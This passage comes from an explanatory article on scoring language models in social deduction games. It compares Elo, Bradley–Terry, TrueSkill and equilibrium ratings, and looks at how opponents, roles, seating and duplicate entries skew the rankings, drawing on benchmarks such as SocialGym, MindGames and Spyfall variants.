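| Kimi | 67.8% | 2.48 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.3% | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Doubao | 57.8% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.4% | 1.71 | 0.71 |

Llama-3-70B has the lowest win rate of the ten models but the sixth-highest average score. Kimi wins less often than Qwen2.5-72B but has a slightly higher average score, which Hu and colleagues attribute to Kimi's more accurate votes. They take this as evidence that the points measure how well a model identifies spies. But the win rates are consistent with 90 games per model, which would mean Kimi won only two fewer games than Qwen2.5-72B, and their average scores differ by only 0.01.

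The public ranking uses total points rather than the average, and an average agent gains one point per game after the fee. GPT-4o would have about 324 points after 100 games at its average score. An average agent would pass that total after 225 games without improving. Even Doubao, the lowest scorer of the ten, would not lose points by playing more games. Accuracy on a question set avoids this problem, because answering more questions at the same skill level does not raise the expected percentage.

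### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Elo, which began as a rating system for chess, adjusts for the strength of the opponent. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each game, both ratings change in proportion to how far the result differed from the prediction:

> new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

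The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. In Multicultural Spyfall, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1136 and Gemma 3 12B has 1003. The difference is 133 points, so the predicted chance that Gemini wins is

> 1 / (1 + 10^(−133/400)) ≈ 0.68

or 68 percent. If Gemma won one game under the Elo update with K set to 32, it would gain about 22 points and Gemini would lose 22. An expected win for Gemini would move each rating by only about 10.

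The update gives recent games more weight, which suits people, because their skill changes. A frozen model's skill stays the same, so the order of its games should not matter. Wibowo and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for the chance of winning but finds the ratings that make all the observed results together most likely. With these ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

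When every pair of models plays equally often, as in Multicultural Spyfall, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the models in the same order as their win rates. The ratings also let readers convert the gap between two models into a predicted win rate. When some pairs play more often than others, the ratings correct for the strength of each model's opponents.

He and colleagues use a version of Bradley–Terry for SocialGym that counts a tie as half a win. They also add regularization to keep the ratings from moving too far apart. Without it, a model that won every game would get an infinite rating, because any finite rating leaves some chance of losing. In the hidden-role games, they count one result for each pair of players on opposite sides, and compute ratings for each side separately as well as for both together.

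A Werewolf game with four villagers and two werewolves produces eight pairwise results. The same side wins all eight, so they contain no more information about who wins than one game does. Treating them as eight separate games would make the margin of error much too small.

Ratings from small tournaments have wide margins of error even when the schedule is balanced. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* presents an Elo ranking for Werewolf based on ten matches between each pair of seven models, or 60 per model. If a model wins half of 60 games, the margin of error on its win rate is 13 percentage points either way, or about 90 Elo points. In Multicultural Spyfall, each model plays 3,000 games, and the margins are only 11 to 13 Elo points. Ratings for a single language and type of secret use a tenth as many games, and their margins are typically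 about 35 points.

### A matchup the ratings get wrong

Bradley–Terry rates each model with one number and assumes that the gaps between ratings add up. If A has a 64 percent chance against B, and B has the same chance against C, the formula gives A a 76 percent chance against C. It cannot represent a model that is strong in general but has trouble with one particular opponent.

Qwen3-30B seems to be such a model. Its rating of 1016 is 13 points higher than Gemma 3 12B's, so it should win about 52 percent of their games, but over 600 matches it won less than 47 percent. Qwen3-30B is rated higher partly because it does better than Gemma against the two Gemini models.

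The gap between prediction and result is about 2.4 standard errors. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a tournament with 15 pairs has 15 chances to produce a large gap. The overall order of the two models is also uncertain. When Wibowo and colleagues redrew the matches at random 1,000 times and refitted the ratings, Qwen3-30B ranked higher 93 percent of the time, short of the 97.5 percent they required. The order also reversed in four of the ten combinations of language and secret.

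Strictly, results are intransitive when they form a cycle, such as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Wibowo and colleagues report no cycle, but they do report a pair in which the lower-rated model won more often, which shows that a leaderboard can be a poor guide to a specific matchup. Accuracy avoids this problem because it measures only the share of questions a model gets right and doesn't predict which model will beat another.

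### Declines that affect every model

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. A benchmark therefore has to choose a reference point for its scale. In Multicultural Spyfall, the six overall ratings average exactly 1000. The six ratings for each combination of language and secret also average 1000, regardless of how well the models play.

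The games in Egyptian Arabic show what this hides:

| | Generic places | Local foods |
|---|---|---|
| Spies' guesses that were correct | 59.5% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating | 1163 | 1157 |
| Qwen3-30B's rating | 1032 | 1032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B's rating | 660 | 664 |
| Average rating of the six models | 1000 | 1000 |

Spies were much worse at identifying local foods than generic places, but these three models' ratings hardly changed. As the spy, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 49 percent of its games by correctly naming the location when the game used generic places, and 25 percent by naming the food when it used local foods. This drop was roughly offset by its results on the majority side, where the share of games it won because the opposing spy guessed wrong rose from 34 to 60 percent. The ratings did reflect some changes in relative performance, as Qwen3-8B gained 70 points and Gemma 3 12B lost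 49.

A shared weakness would lower every model's accuracy on a fixed question set about Egyptian food, but it would not show up in ratings, which only measure models relative to each other. For the same reason, ratings cannot show whether models as a group have improved since last year. A model's rating will usually fall as stronger models join the pool, even if it plays as well as before.

### TrueSkill

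Elo gives a newcomer and a veteran with the same rating the same prediction, although the newcomer's strength is much less certain. TrueSkill, which MindGames uses, keeps two numbers for each agent: an estimate of its skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. According to *MINDGAMES*, every agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. For a game between two players without draws, the standard update is

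> c = √(2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²)
>
> t = (μ_W − μ_L) / c
>
> winner's new μ = μ_W + (σ_W²/c) × φ(t)/Φ(t)
>
> loser's new μ = μ_L − (σ_L²/c) × φ(t)/Φ(t)

W and L stand for the winner and the loser, and β measures how much luck affects a single game. φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. The ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) measures how surprising the result is. It is 0.29 when a clear favorite wins (t = 1) and 1.53 when the same favorite loses (t = −1), so the upset changes the ratings about five times as much.

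With the usual β of 25/6, the first game between two new agents moves the winner from 25 to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8. Both uncertainties fall from 8.3 to 7.2, so the next game will usually have a smaller effect. In a team game, TrueSkill adds up the members' skills and adjusts each member's estimate after the game. This suits Secret Mafia, where teammates come from different entrants, but a simple sum may greatly understate the effect of a villager who can convince the others.

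Readers can also use TrueSkill's uncertainty to judge whether a close ranking is reliable. In the Secret Mafia final, the top two small agents had ratings of 27.2 and 23.8, each with a margin of 2.8. Even if 2.8 is a full 95 percent margin, the margin on the difference is about 4.0, larger than the gap of 3.4. It is therefore uncertain which agent was better, even before accounting for how many games ended in forfeits.

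The MindGames organizers compared TrueSkill with total reward, the sum of an agent's results over all its games. In the track that combined Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, total rewards ranged from about −120 to at least +150, while ratings ranged from about 0 to 50. The organizers call the range of ratings narrow and conclude that TrueSkill can obscure large differences in performance. But the two scales have different units, so their ranges can't be compared directly. With the usual β, a 10-point gap in skill means about a 95 percent chance of winning a two-player game, so 50 points is a very wide range.

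Total reward, like the points in WiS, can favor agents that play more games. The top three small agents played 98, 105 and 243 games of Colonel Blotto. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that won 60 percent of its games would get about 20 points in 98 games and 49 in 243.

In Secret Mafia, TrueSkill ratings and total rewards ranked the divisions in opposite orders. The small agents had higher ratings but total rewards near zero, while agents in the unlimited division, which had no cap on model size, had lower ratings and higher rewards. The organizers explain the small agents' results by noting that evenly matched agents should win about as often as they lose, and that an agent can gain rating points when its opponents forfeit.

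The second reason is plausible, given how many games ended that way, but a more basic problem with the comparison is that agents in the two divisions faced different opponents. From a starting value of 25, the best small agent finished with 27.2 and the best unlimited agent with 13.9, but this does not show that the small agent was better. The organizers treat comparisons between divisions as only a rough guide. "Near zero" is also a strange description of RLGaming's small agent, which won 73 percent of its 130 games. If wins counted as 1 and losses as −1, its total would be about +60.

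*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* deals with forfeits more directly. Its statistical model estimates how likely a game is to end early, for example through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, separately from who wins the games that finish. A language model can then have one score for reliability and another for skill. The data came from about 38,000 matches across 30 games, played by 57 language models and some human players. The method covers only two-player games, so it would need to be extended for a six-player game such as Secret Mafia.

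Frozen opponents can keep ratings on the same scale from year to year. When someone tests a new agent with the reference set that the MindGames organizers released, the reference agents keep their 2025 ratings and only the new agent's rating changes. However, the test can become saturated, like a fixed question set, once new agents beat the four Secret Mafia reference agents almost every time.

### When duplicates change the ranking

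If results followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a model's opponents would affect only the precision of its rating. When some matchups do not fit the formula, the ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. Qwen3-30B would gain on Gemma 3 12B if the tournament added more models like Gemini. With enough copies of Qwen3-30B in the pool, Gemma would move ahead of it, because Gemma beats each copy more often than the copies beat one another.

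Suppose that A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each 80 percent of the time. All three have the same win rate and rating. Then someone enters three more copies of C, and every entry plays every other equally often.

| Model | Win rate, one copy of C | Rating | Win rate, four copies of C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1000 | 68% | 1111 |
| B | 50% | 1000 | 32% | 889 |
| C | 50% | 1000 | 50% | 1000 |

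None of the models has changed, but A is now 222 points ahead of B. The formula predicts from that gap that A will win 78 percent of their games, but A wins only 20 percent.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed the same weakness in *Deviation Ratings* with a modified rock–paper–scissors game. When they gave every opponent equal weight, rock came first in a balanced population of strategies, but scissors came first once most of the population played something close to paper. By choosing the population, they could rank any of the three first.

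Open ladders can easily end up with near-copies of the same agent. Teams in MindGames submitted more than 12 agents each on average, and many were presumably versions of one another. The ten models in SocialGym are distinct, but they come from three families, and models from the same family may share weaknesses.

Duplicate test material can have a similar effect. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 models by comparing pairs of answers to 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Adding 250 redundant copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly dropped that model well below first place in the Elo ranking.

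This experiment copied prompts, so it does not directly show what copying players would do. Duplicate questions can also distort accuracy if a set contains many versions of a question that one model finds hard. But a model's accuracy does not depend on which other models take the test, and anyone with the question list can find and remove the duplicates.

The mix of games in a benchmark raises the same issue. Hidden-role games make up 43 percent of the competitive games behind SocialGym's overall rating, so they influence it heavily. When He and colleagues gave each of their five families of games equal weight, the ranking of the ten models stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96.

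Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers try to maximize Elo. Each simulated model had several skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of them. At every step, a new model joined with whichever improvements gave it the highest rating. The models increasingly specialized in the skills the prompts covered most. The simulation greatly simplifies how developers behave, but the incentive is realistic because improving at the most common kind of test raises an average fastest.

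### Equilibrium ratings and Kaggle's Werewolf board

Equilibrium ratings are designed to ignore duplicates. Imagine two people who each choose a model from the pool to play for them, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. They may choose at random, with any probabilities they like. At an equilibrium, neither person can expect to gain by changing their choice while the other's stays the same. The rating of a model m is then

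> rating of m = payoff from choosing m − payoff at the equilibrium

where the other person keeps to the equilibrium in both cases. Since no change can bring a gain, the highest possible rating is zero.

In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium is to choose each with probability 1/3, and all three models get a rating of zero. With four copies of C, the copies have a combined probability of 1/3, and the ratings stay at zero. A model that wins 20 percent of its games against each of the three would get a rating of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, with or without the copies.

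These ratings are still relative. If a new model beat each of A, B and C 60 percent of the time, the equilibrium would consist of the new model alone. Its rating would be zero, and the other three would fall to −0.2 without playing any worse. As with Elo, the ratings would not show a decline in play shared by the whole pool.

The calculation gets harder when Liu and colleagues add a third player, who chooses the prompt and gets points for prompts that separate the two models. Such a game can have many equilibria, just as driving on the left and driving on the right both work if everyone does the same. They select one using a measure of randomness that counts identical choices as one. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first under this method even when they added 500 redundant prompts. Without the added prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places. Since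 Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, its first place is poor evidence that it was the best model, but this does not affect the finding that the ranking was stable.

Marris and colleagues use a different method that also works for any number of players. They look for a joint plan, which may coordinate the players' choices, that minimizes the most any player could gain by switching to one fixed choice. They then fix the ratings that this step determines and repeat it for the remaining choices. The resulting ratings are unique, even if several plans produce them.

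Both methods are designed to resist exact copies, but two copies of a language model will rarely have identical records over a limited number of games. Liu and colleagues found that their ranking changed only gradually when they added near-copies of prompts. They also found that a small share of the prompts, those that separated the strongest models, had much of the influence on the ratings. Errors on those prompts could therefore affect the ratings more than they would affect a plain average.

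Ties are common too. When Marris and colleagues applied their method to LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, four models shared first place because each had different strengths. In a small example from *polarix*, Google DeepMind's software library for calculating equilibrium ratings, one generalist gets the top rating of zero. The three specialists are still chosen with substantial probability at the equilibrium, because the generalist is not the best at every task.

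Kaggle's public Werewolf ranking has a column headed "Equilibrium Rating", next to the average cost of running each model for a game. Kelly does not give the formula. Google DeepMind, Kaggle's partner in Game Arena, developed the methods above, so the column probably uses a version of them. On January 22, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second. These ranks are relative to the models on the board at the time, so they do not show how either would do against models released since.

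Readers can convert a 133-point Elo gap into a 68 percent chance of winning, even if the prediction is sometimes wrong. They can't do this with a gap between two equilibrium ratings, because each rating measures performance against the equilibrium mixture of models. Two models could both be rated zero even though one wins 80 percent of their games, as A does against C.

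## Opponents, roles and seats

Two equally skilled models can finish a tournament with different ratings because one spoke first or played the easier side more often, or met weaker opponents. Shuffling removes some of these differences and a balanced schedule removes others, but a game score always depends partly on the other players.

### Voting without clues

In *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Liang and colleagues checked whether votes in SpyGame depend on anything besides the clues. They told every player to output only a row of dots and then held a vote. Without clues, unbiased voters would give each of the four speaking positions 25 percent of the votes. Each voter chose from a list of the other three players, so each place on the list would get 33 percent.

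| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by speaking position | 32.5% | 27.6% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Votes by place on the voter's list | 43.4% | 6.6% | 50.0% | – |

The first speaker got about two-thirds more votes than the last. The order of the listed options had an even stronger effect. The last option got more votes than the first, although the paper's text emphasizes the votes for the first.

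This bias could badly distort a game if the program always listed the players in number order. Player 1 would come first on everyone else's list and Player 4 would come last. If every voter had the bias in the table, Player 4 would get 37.5 percent of the votes and Player 2 would get 14 percent, even with no evidence against either player.

Liang and colleagues also tried three sets of names. When the players were Jack, Mary, Alice and Tom, voters favored Jack and Tom. Those two came first and last, so some of their extra votes may have come from the order of the options. With Aaron One, Barbara Two, Charlie Three and David Four, voters favored Charlie and David. "Player 1" to "Player 4" produced the smallest differences in votes, so the main experiments use those names.

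Language models have similar biases in multiple-choice tests, where an option's label can influence whether they pick it. Those biases affect only the tested model's own answers, whereas in a game a model can also lose because of the other voters' biases.

SpyGame shuffles the speaking order and the options. Over many games, this stops the bias from favoring any one player, but it doesn't improve individual votes. A voter who picks the last name half the time is still ignoring the clues, which adds noise to the results. The bias may well be weaker in real games, where voters have clues to use.

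Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* measured the effect of speaking order in real play. It used the Impostor Game, a four-player relative of Who is the Spy in which the impostor gets a different word from the other players. Nine models played 90,720 games across five modes, in random speaking order. Speaking in the middle or late reduced the impostor's chances by 1.11 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.64).

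If this refers to the odds of winning, the effect is the opposite of the one in the dots test, where later speakers drew fewer votes. Both results could be right, because a player that outputs dots can't learn from earlier clues or give itself away. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with the range of impostor win rates, from 27.8 to 69.0 percent. Distinguishing a one-point difference from chance would take about 31,000 games, so a random speaking order is probably enough for most benchmarks.

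In some programs, the speaking order depends on how the game is played. In Foaster's Werewolf benchmark, players choose in each round whether to defend themselves, attack someone or analyze the situation, and the defenders speak first. This makes the debate more natural, but a model that attracts many accusations will also speak early more often, and shuffling cannot balance that.

### Mirrored games

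Mirrored games balance out lucky deals within each pair of games, while shuffling does so only over many games. Typically, two models play the same deal twice and swap sides in between, so each gets the easier side once.

Suppose that between equally skilled models, the village wins 80 percent of games on half of all deals, and the werewolves win 80 percent on the other half. Then 64 mirrored games would compare two models as precisely as 100 games with separate deals.

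The two deals have to match in every detail that matters. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) describes two corrections to mismatched deals. The benchmark uses roles from Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf, including the Drunk, who wrongly believes that they have a different role. Until April 15, 2026, that false role could differ between the two games of a pair. Two days after fixing this, the developers also gave both games the same random seed, the number that determines all the program's random choices, so that they would start from the same set-up.

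Games with the same start can play out differently. In SocialGym's replays of Survivor, the winner changed almost as often as it would have by chance. Mirroring would do little to reduce the number of games needed there, but it would still ensure that both models play each side equally often.

### The advantage of being a werewolf

A model's side usually matters much more than its seat. *MINDGAMES* measures the effect of role as role advantage, which is an agent's win rate in one role minus its average win rate across all its roles. Role advantages were centered on zero in Codenames, but in Secret Mafia agents consistently won more often as the mafia and less often as the detective, the doctor or an ordinary villager.

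The organizers conclude that the mafia has an inherent strategic advantage. The rules do favor it, but forfeits by village players probably helped the mafia too. The agents' design also matters, since one team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16 to 60 percent, while the agent's win rate as the mafia stayed between 88 and 96 percent.

In a game that favors one side, getting one role too often can distort a model's average win rate. Suppose a model wins 80 percent of its games as the mafia and 40 percent on the village side. If it plays as the mafia in a third of its games, as it should, its expected average is 53 percent. Over 50 games, the minimum in the MindGames final, chance could easily make it mafia in as few as 10 games or as many as 23, which would change its expected average to 48 or 58 percent.

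The remedy is to report a win rate for each role and combine these rates with fixed weights. The MindGames organizers recommend publishing the results for each role and keeping the roles in their normal proportions.

A fixed question set avoids this problem because it gives every model the same task. A test would have a similar problem if it gave one model mostly algebra and another mostly geometry, then compared their percentage scores.

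### Ratings for each side

A single average also doesn't show which side a model plays well. He and colleagues therefore rate each model separately on the majority and minority sides. Some of the largest differences are in Resistance, where players propose teams for missions and hidden spies can sabotage them.

| Model | Rating on the Resistance side | Rating as the spies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
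| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 | −220 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 603 | 1050 | +447 |

GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models on the Resistance side, but average as the spies. It did well at keeping spies off its teams. It and the other two GPT models included a spy in 43 to 53 percent of the teams they proposed, compared with 79 percent for random choices. Qwen2.5-3B was also average as the spies, but had the lowest rating on the Resistance side.

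A model's two ratings may differ partly because one side is easier to play. To estimate this effect, He and colleagues have every player move at random. The effect should be the same for all models, so it cannot explain why these two models' ratings differ in opposite directions. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because each model played only 27 games on each side of Resistance.

Foaster also gives separate Werewolf ratings for wolves and villagers. GPT-5 has a wolf rating of 1508, while seven other models, including Kimi-K2 at 1168, are between 1103 and 1242. Each model played about 30 games as the wolves in the first tournament, so the margin of error is roughly 125 points. GPT-5's lead is therefore convincing, but most of the differences among the other models are too small to rank them reliably.

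Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found a closer link between performance in different roles. They built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, in which imposters secretly kill crewmates while the crewmates complete missions and vote on whom to eject. Twelve models that can process images played 1,152 matches, with every model facing every other model and itself. Their win rates as imposters and as crewmates had a correlation of 0.71, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that the underlying model matters more than skills specific to one role.

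That conclusion may not apply to games played only by talking. In Minecraft, both sides need to move around, find the right places and carry out plans, so a model that is bad at these things will do badly in either role. A correlation of 0.71 also means that the win rate in one role explains only about half of the variation in the other.

The relation between skills and wins can also differ by role. In the Impostor Game, Fu found that models that detected impostors more accurately tended to get better results, but the correlation of 0.61 could be chance (p = 0.17). Mirakhor (2026) analyzed more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 model families. Ratings based on win rates reflected how well models detected impostors as crewmates, but not how well they deceived others as impostors, so these ratings could mislead anyone worried about a model's ability to deceive.

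### Changing the number of players

Designers can make the sides more even by changing how many players each has. The effect isn't always obvious. Consider a simple version of Werewolf without special roles, in which two werewolves kill one villager each night and every survivor is equally likely to be voted out each day:

| Werewolves and villagers | Village wins |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 13% |
| 2 and 5 | 8% |
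| 2 and 6 | 23% |

A fifth villager makes the game harder for the village, because it adds another innocent suspect and the village still has to vote out a werewolf on both of the first two days, as it does with four. With six villagers, the village can make one mistake and still win. Werewolves who vote together would do better than they do in this model.

In a pilot of the Minecraft game, Ahn and colleagues compared two imposters against four, five and six crewmates. They used six crewmates in the main experiments, and the sides were fairly even. When the same model played both sides, the imposters won 87 of 192 matches (45 percent).

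However, the balance depended heavily on the software around the models. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, the imposters won 60 percent of 48 matches against crewmates with one combination of memory and planning, and 25 percent against crewmates with another. So the best ratio for one set of agents may be a poor choice for another.

Advice in the prompt can have a similar effect. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide after ten games against itself, then gave the guide to its werewolves. Their win rate against ordinary GPT-5-mini villagers rose from 37 to 67 percent.

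A game with balanced win rates may still not test what its designers want it to. In the 192 Minecraft matches, the crewmates won 105 times, but only seven of those wins came from voting out the imposters. They won the other 98 by completing their missions, so their overall win rate is a poor measure of how well they could identify imposters.

A benchmark can also leave the sides uneven and have every model play both equally often. This is fair, but less efficient if one side nearly always wins, because most games then provide little information about the models. Changing the number of players between editions solves that problem but makes old and new scores hard to compare.

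### Weak hosts and strong tables

The simplest choice is to give every model the same opponents, like the GPT-3.5-Turbo players in SpyGame. Several other benchmarks listed by He and colleagues also do this. LLMArena tests models on one side against GPT-3.5, MAgIC tests them on both sides against GPT-4, and AvalonBench tests them on both sides against bots.

Weak hosts make good models hard to tell apart. The table below uses the Elo formula to predict how two models rated 1200 and 1300 would do against weak and strong hosts.

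| Hosts' rating | Model rated 1200 wins | Model rated 1300 wins | Games per model to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 91% | 95% | about 360 |
| 1250 | 43% | 57% | about 90 |

Weak hosts have the same effect as a question set that is too easy. They can also reward the wrong skills, since a spy who knows that the hosts tend to suspect the first speaker can win more often without giving better clues. Very strong hosts make the test too hard, and weak models will lose nearly every game.

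Some strategies work only against weak opponents. In one game on Foaster's board, the real Seer, played by GPT-OSS-120B, correctly identified a Grok 4 werewolf. The werewolf claimed to be the Seer and accused GPT-OSS-120B of being a werewolf. The other surviving villager believed the Grok 4 player, and the village lost its real Seer. In another game, Grok 4's two werewolves faced a village of Qwen3 players, who noticed that the two always defended each other. The village voted one out, and the Witch poisoned the other the next night.

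Foaster chose these single games as illustrations, so they do not prove that either village was generally stronger. Its descriptions of the models' styles are even weaker evidence, since its one-line summaries of Grok 4 and GPT-5-mini are identical. But the transcripts show why a model's results against one opponent can be a poor guide to its results against another.

A round-robin gives each model nearly the same mix of weak and strong opponents, but the score is still an average over the particular models entered. If half of them are poor at spotting lies, a model that lies crudely will score well.

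A useful report would therefore give results against each opponent as well as the average, so readers could see whether a model beats every opponent by a little or owes its average mostly to beating a few weak ones. SocialGym has six games per pair and game type, which is far too few for reliable results against individual opponents.

### Playing with copies of yourself

When a tournament fills a whole side with one model, the teammates tend to reason alike, so they may interpret one another's hints better than a mix of different models would. They may also make the same mistakes.

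Suppose three villagers each identify the werewolf correctly 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right 78 percent of the time. If the villagers are copies that always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70 percent.

Similarity between hidden teammates can also expose them. In another of Foaster's games, two GPT-5-mini werewolves accused the same villager of "leadership posturing" without a concrete example. A villager pointed out that one mirrored the other "point for point", and the village voted out a werewolf. Two different models would probably have chosen different words. A poor result for the pair could therefore make GPT-5-mini seem worse at lying than it is when its partner is a different model.

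Copies don't always cooperate well either. In a game between less capable models, two werewolves exchanged eight messages, repeatedly agreeing to kill the same player and asking each other to confirm.

More information about teammates may not help. The Impostor Game includes "team-aware" and "team-blind" coordination, and Fu reports that the team-aware version, which had more information, did worse. Mirakhor concludes more generally that high scores in self-play, where a model plays with copies of itself, can hide poor coordination.

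In Secret Mafia at MindGames, teammates usually came from different entrants. This is closer to working with unfamiliar partners, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A good villager can lose because its three teammates trust the wrong player. An agent needs many games with varied teammates before such luck averages out.

A benchmark would ideally use both teams of copies and mixed teams, because they measure different abilities. A model that does well only with its own copies may rely on shared habits, and it is worse at cooperating with unfamiliar players, at least those in the test, than a model that does equally well in mixed teams.

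### A frozen set of opponents

After the contest, the MindGames organizers released MG-Ref, a set of frozen agents meant to preserve a varied group of players for later testing. They chose agents with high ratings and low forfeit rates from the division for small open-weight models. For Secret Mafia, these are the agents from RLGaming, Tungsten, Odyssean and Phoebus, which had ratings from 12.5 to 27.2 and forfeited between 0 and 9 percent of their games, compared with 33 percent for Phoenix.

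The schedule for Secret Mafia covers each choice of the reference agent that fills two seats and each seat for the new agent, and repeats every combination four times:

> 4 duplicates × 6 seats × 4 repeats = 96 games

The fixed schedule and frozen ratings remove the incentive to repeatedly play weak agents for points. MG-Ref has shorter schedules for the other games in MindGames. The Codenames schedule has 36 games, in which the new agent plays all four roles and rotates through three teammates.

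The program reports win rates by role, but the samples are small. In 96 games of Secret Mafia, an agent should play a mafia member about 32 times and the doctor about 16 times, so the margins of error for those win rates are about 17 and 25 percentage points.

Three of the four opponents may also be similar to one another. The organizers converted the agents' messages into numerical vectors and found two clusters, one with only Tungsten's agent and one with the other three. This method compares wording more than strategy, but a new agent could still do well at most MG-Ref tables by learning to handle a single style.

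Freezing the opponents also brings back a weakness of fixed question sets. Developers can train a new agent against the same four opponents until it learns their habits, much as a model can learn leaked test questions. The risk is realistic, since RLGaming reported that its trained agents overfitted to particular troop-placement patterns in Colonel Blotto. A high MG-Ref score could therefore reflect familiarity with four agents from 2025 rather than skill at the game.

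Even without such training, the scores will become less useful over time. The reference agents all use models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so strong new agents may soon saturate the test. The organizers also expect MG-Ref's ratings to diverge from those on future live leaderboards, where new agents keep joining.

When someone updates the set of four agents, the extended schedule could keep some old agents alongside the new ones so that new scores can be compared with earlier ones. Replacing all four at once would remove that basis for comparison. Testing new entrants against a few opponents that their developers had never seen would also help to detect overfitting.

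## What a win does not show

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. A spy's win rate in Spyfall does not measure deception alone, because the program records the same win whether the spy deceived the other players, worked out the location early and named it, or won because the others voted badly.

Fixed question sets have a smaller version of this problem. A model can answer "B" to the parcel item because it has followed what Nadia knows, because it remembers the item, or by luck. But the item tests a single inference, and its author can change one detail at a time to see which explanation holds. A game combines dozens of decisions by several players, so to find out why a model won, researchers need event-level measures, which come from single statements, votes or beliefs inside the game.

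### How four spies won

An early attempt is Kim's Spyfall variant, from *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game*. Six citizens know a location and one spy does not. On each turn, a player questions or accuses another, and an accusation ends the game if everyone except the accuser and the accused agrees on it. From the second turn, the spy also privately reports its best guess at the location and how certain it is. Once its certainty reaches 9 out of 10, the program announces the guess and the game ends. If the game is still going after nine turns, all the players vote. The spy wins if it names the location or if the others vote out a citizen. The citizens win if the final vote is tied.

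Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B as the spy. Each played 21 games against strong citizens (GPT-4) and 21 against weak ones (Llama 2), for a total of 168 games. All four models are now very old, but the results still clearly show how much a win rate can leave out.

Against strong citizens, GPT-4 won most often, in 81 percent of its games. Llama 2 survived longest, reaching the ninth turn in every game, while GPT-4's games lasted 5.8 turns on average. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how each model's 21 games ended:

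| Spy | Won by naming the location | Won through votes | Lost by a wrong guess | Lost through votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 1 |

GPT-4 won mainly by working out the location. A vote decided only five of its games, so its 81 percent win rate is good evidence that it can infer but weak evidence that it can deceive.

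As the spy, Llama 2 never announced a guess, so the final vote settled all 21 of its games. It won 11 of them without hiding well. The citizens cast 45 percent of their votes against it, compared with about 17 percent if they had chosen at random, and it won when they agreed on the wrong player. If all seven players voted at random, the spy would win about 46 percent of final votes, so Llama 2's 11 wins are no evidence of skill.

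The weak citizens said the location's name in 63 of their 84 games, which made guessing much easier. GPT-4 and Gemini each won 19 of 21 games against them. GPT-4 guessed the location in all 19, while Gemini guessed it in 12 and won the other seven through votes.

### Seven measures and four kinds of mistake

Kim and colleagues use seven event-level measures to separate these skills. The first four in the table cover what they call subtext inference, and the last three cover what they call deceptive control. The results come from games against strong citizens, except those for information catching, which requires citizens who leak information.

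| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess success | Announced guesses that were right | 81% | 50% | 28% | – |
| Notice rate | Games in which the spy identified the location, announced or not | 62% | 33% | 29% | 10% |
| Information catching | Games with a correct guess, among those where a citizen named the location | 88% | 61% | 93% | 20% |
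| Information deduction | Games with a correct guess, among those where no citizen named it | 62% | 30% | 29% | 0% |
| Caught rate | Lost games in which the citizens voted for the spy | 25% | 22% | 7% | 100% |
| Vote rate | Citizens' votes that went to the spy | 33% | 36% | 25% | 45% |
| Vote entropy | How widely the citizens' votes were spread | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5's win rate alone could not have shown that it was much better at information catching than at information deduction. It did very well when a citizen gave the location away and poorly when it had to combine hints.

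The measures of deception are less reliable. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was the best at deceptive control, partly because of its caught rate of 7 percent. But GPT-3.5 ended 18 of its 21 games by guessing, usually wrongly, so the citizens rarely had a chance to vote for it. Its vote rate comes from only 12 votes. High vote entropy is supposed to be good for the spy because it means suspicion is scattered, but the spy also benefits when everyone votes for the same innocent player, which makes the entropy zero.

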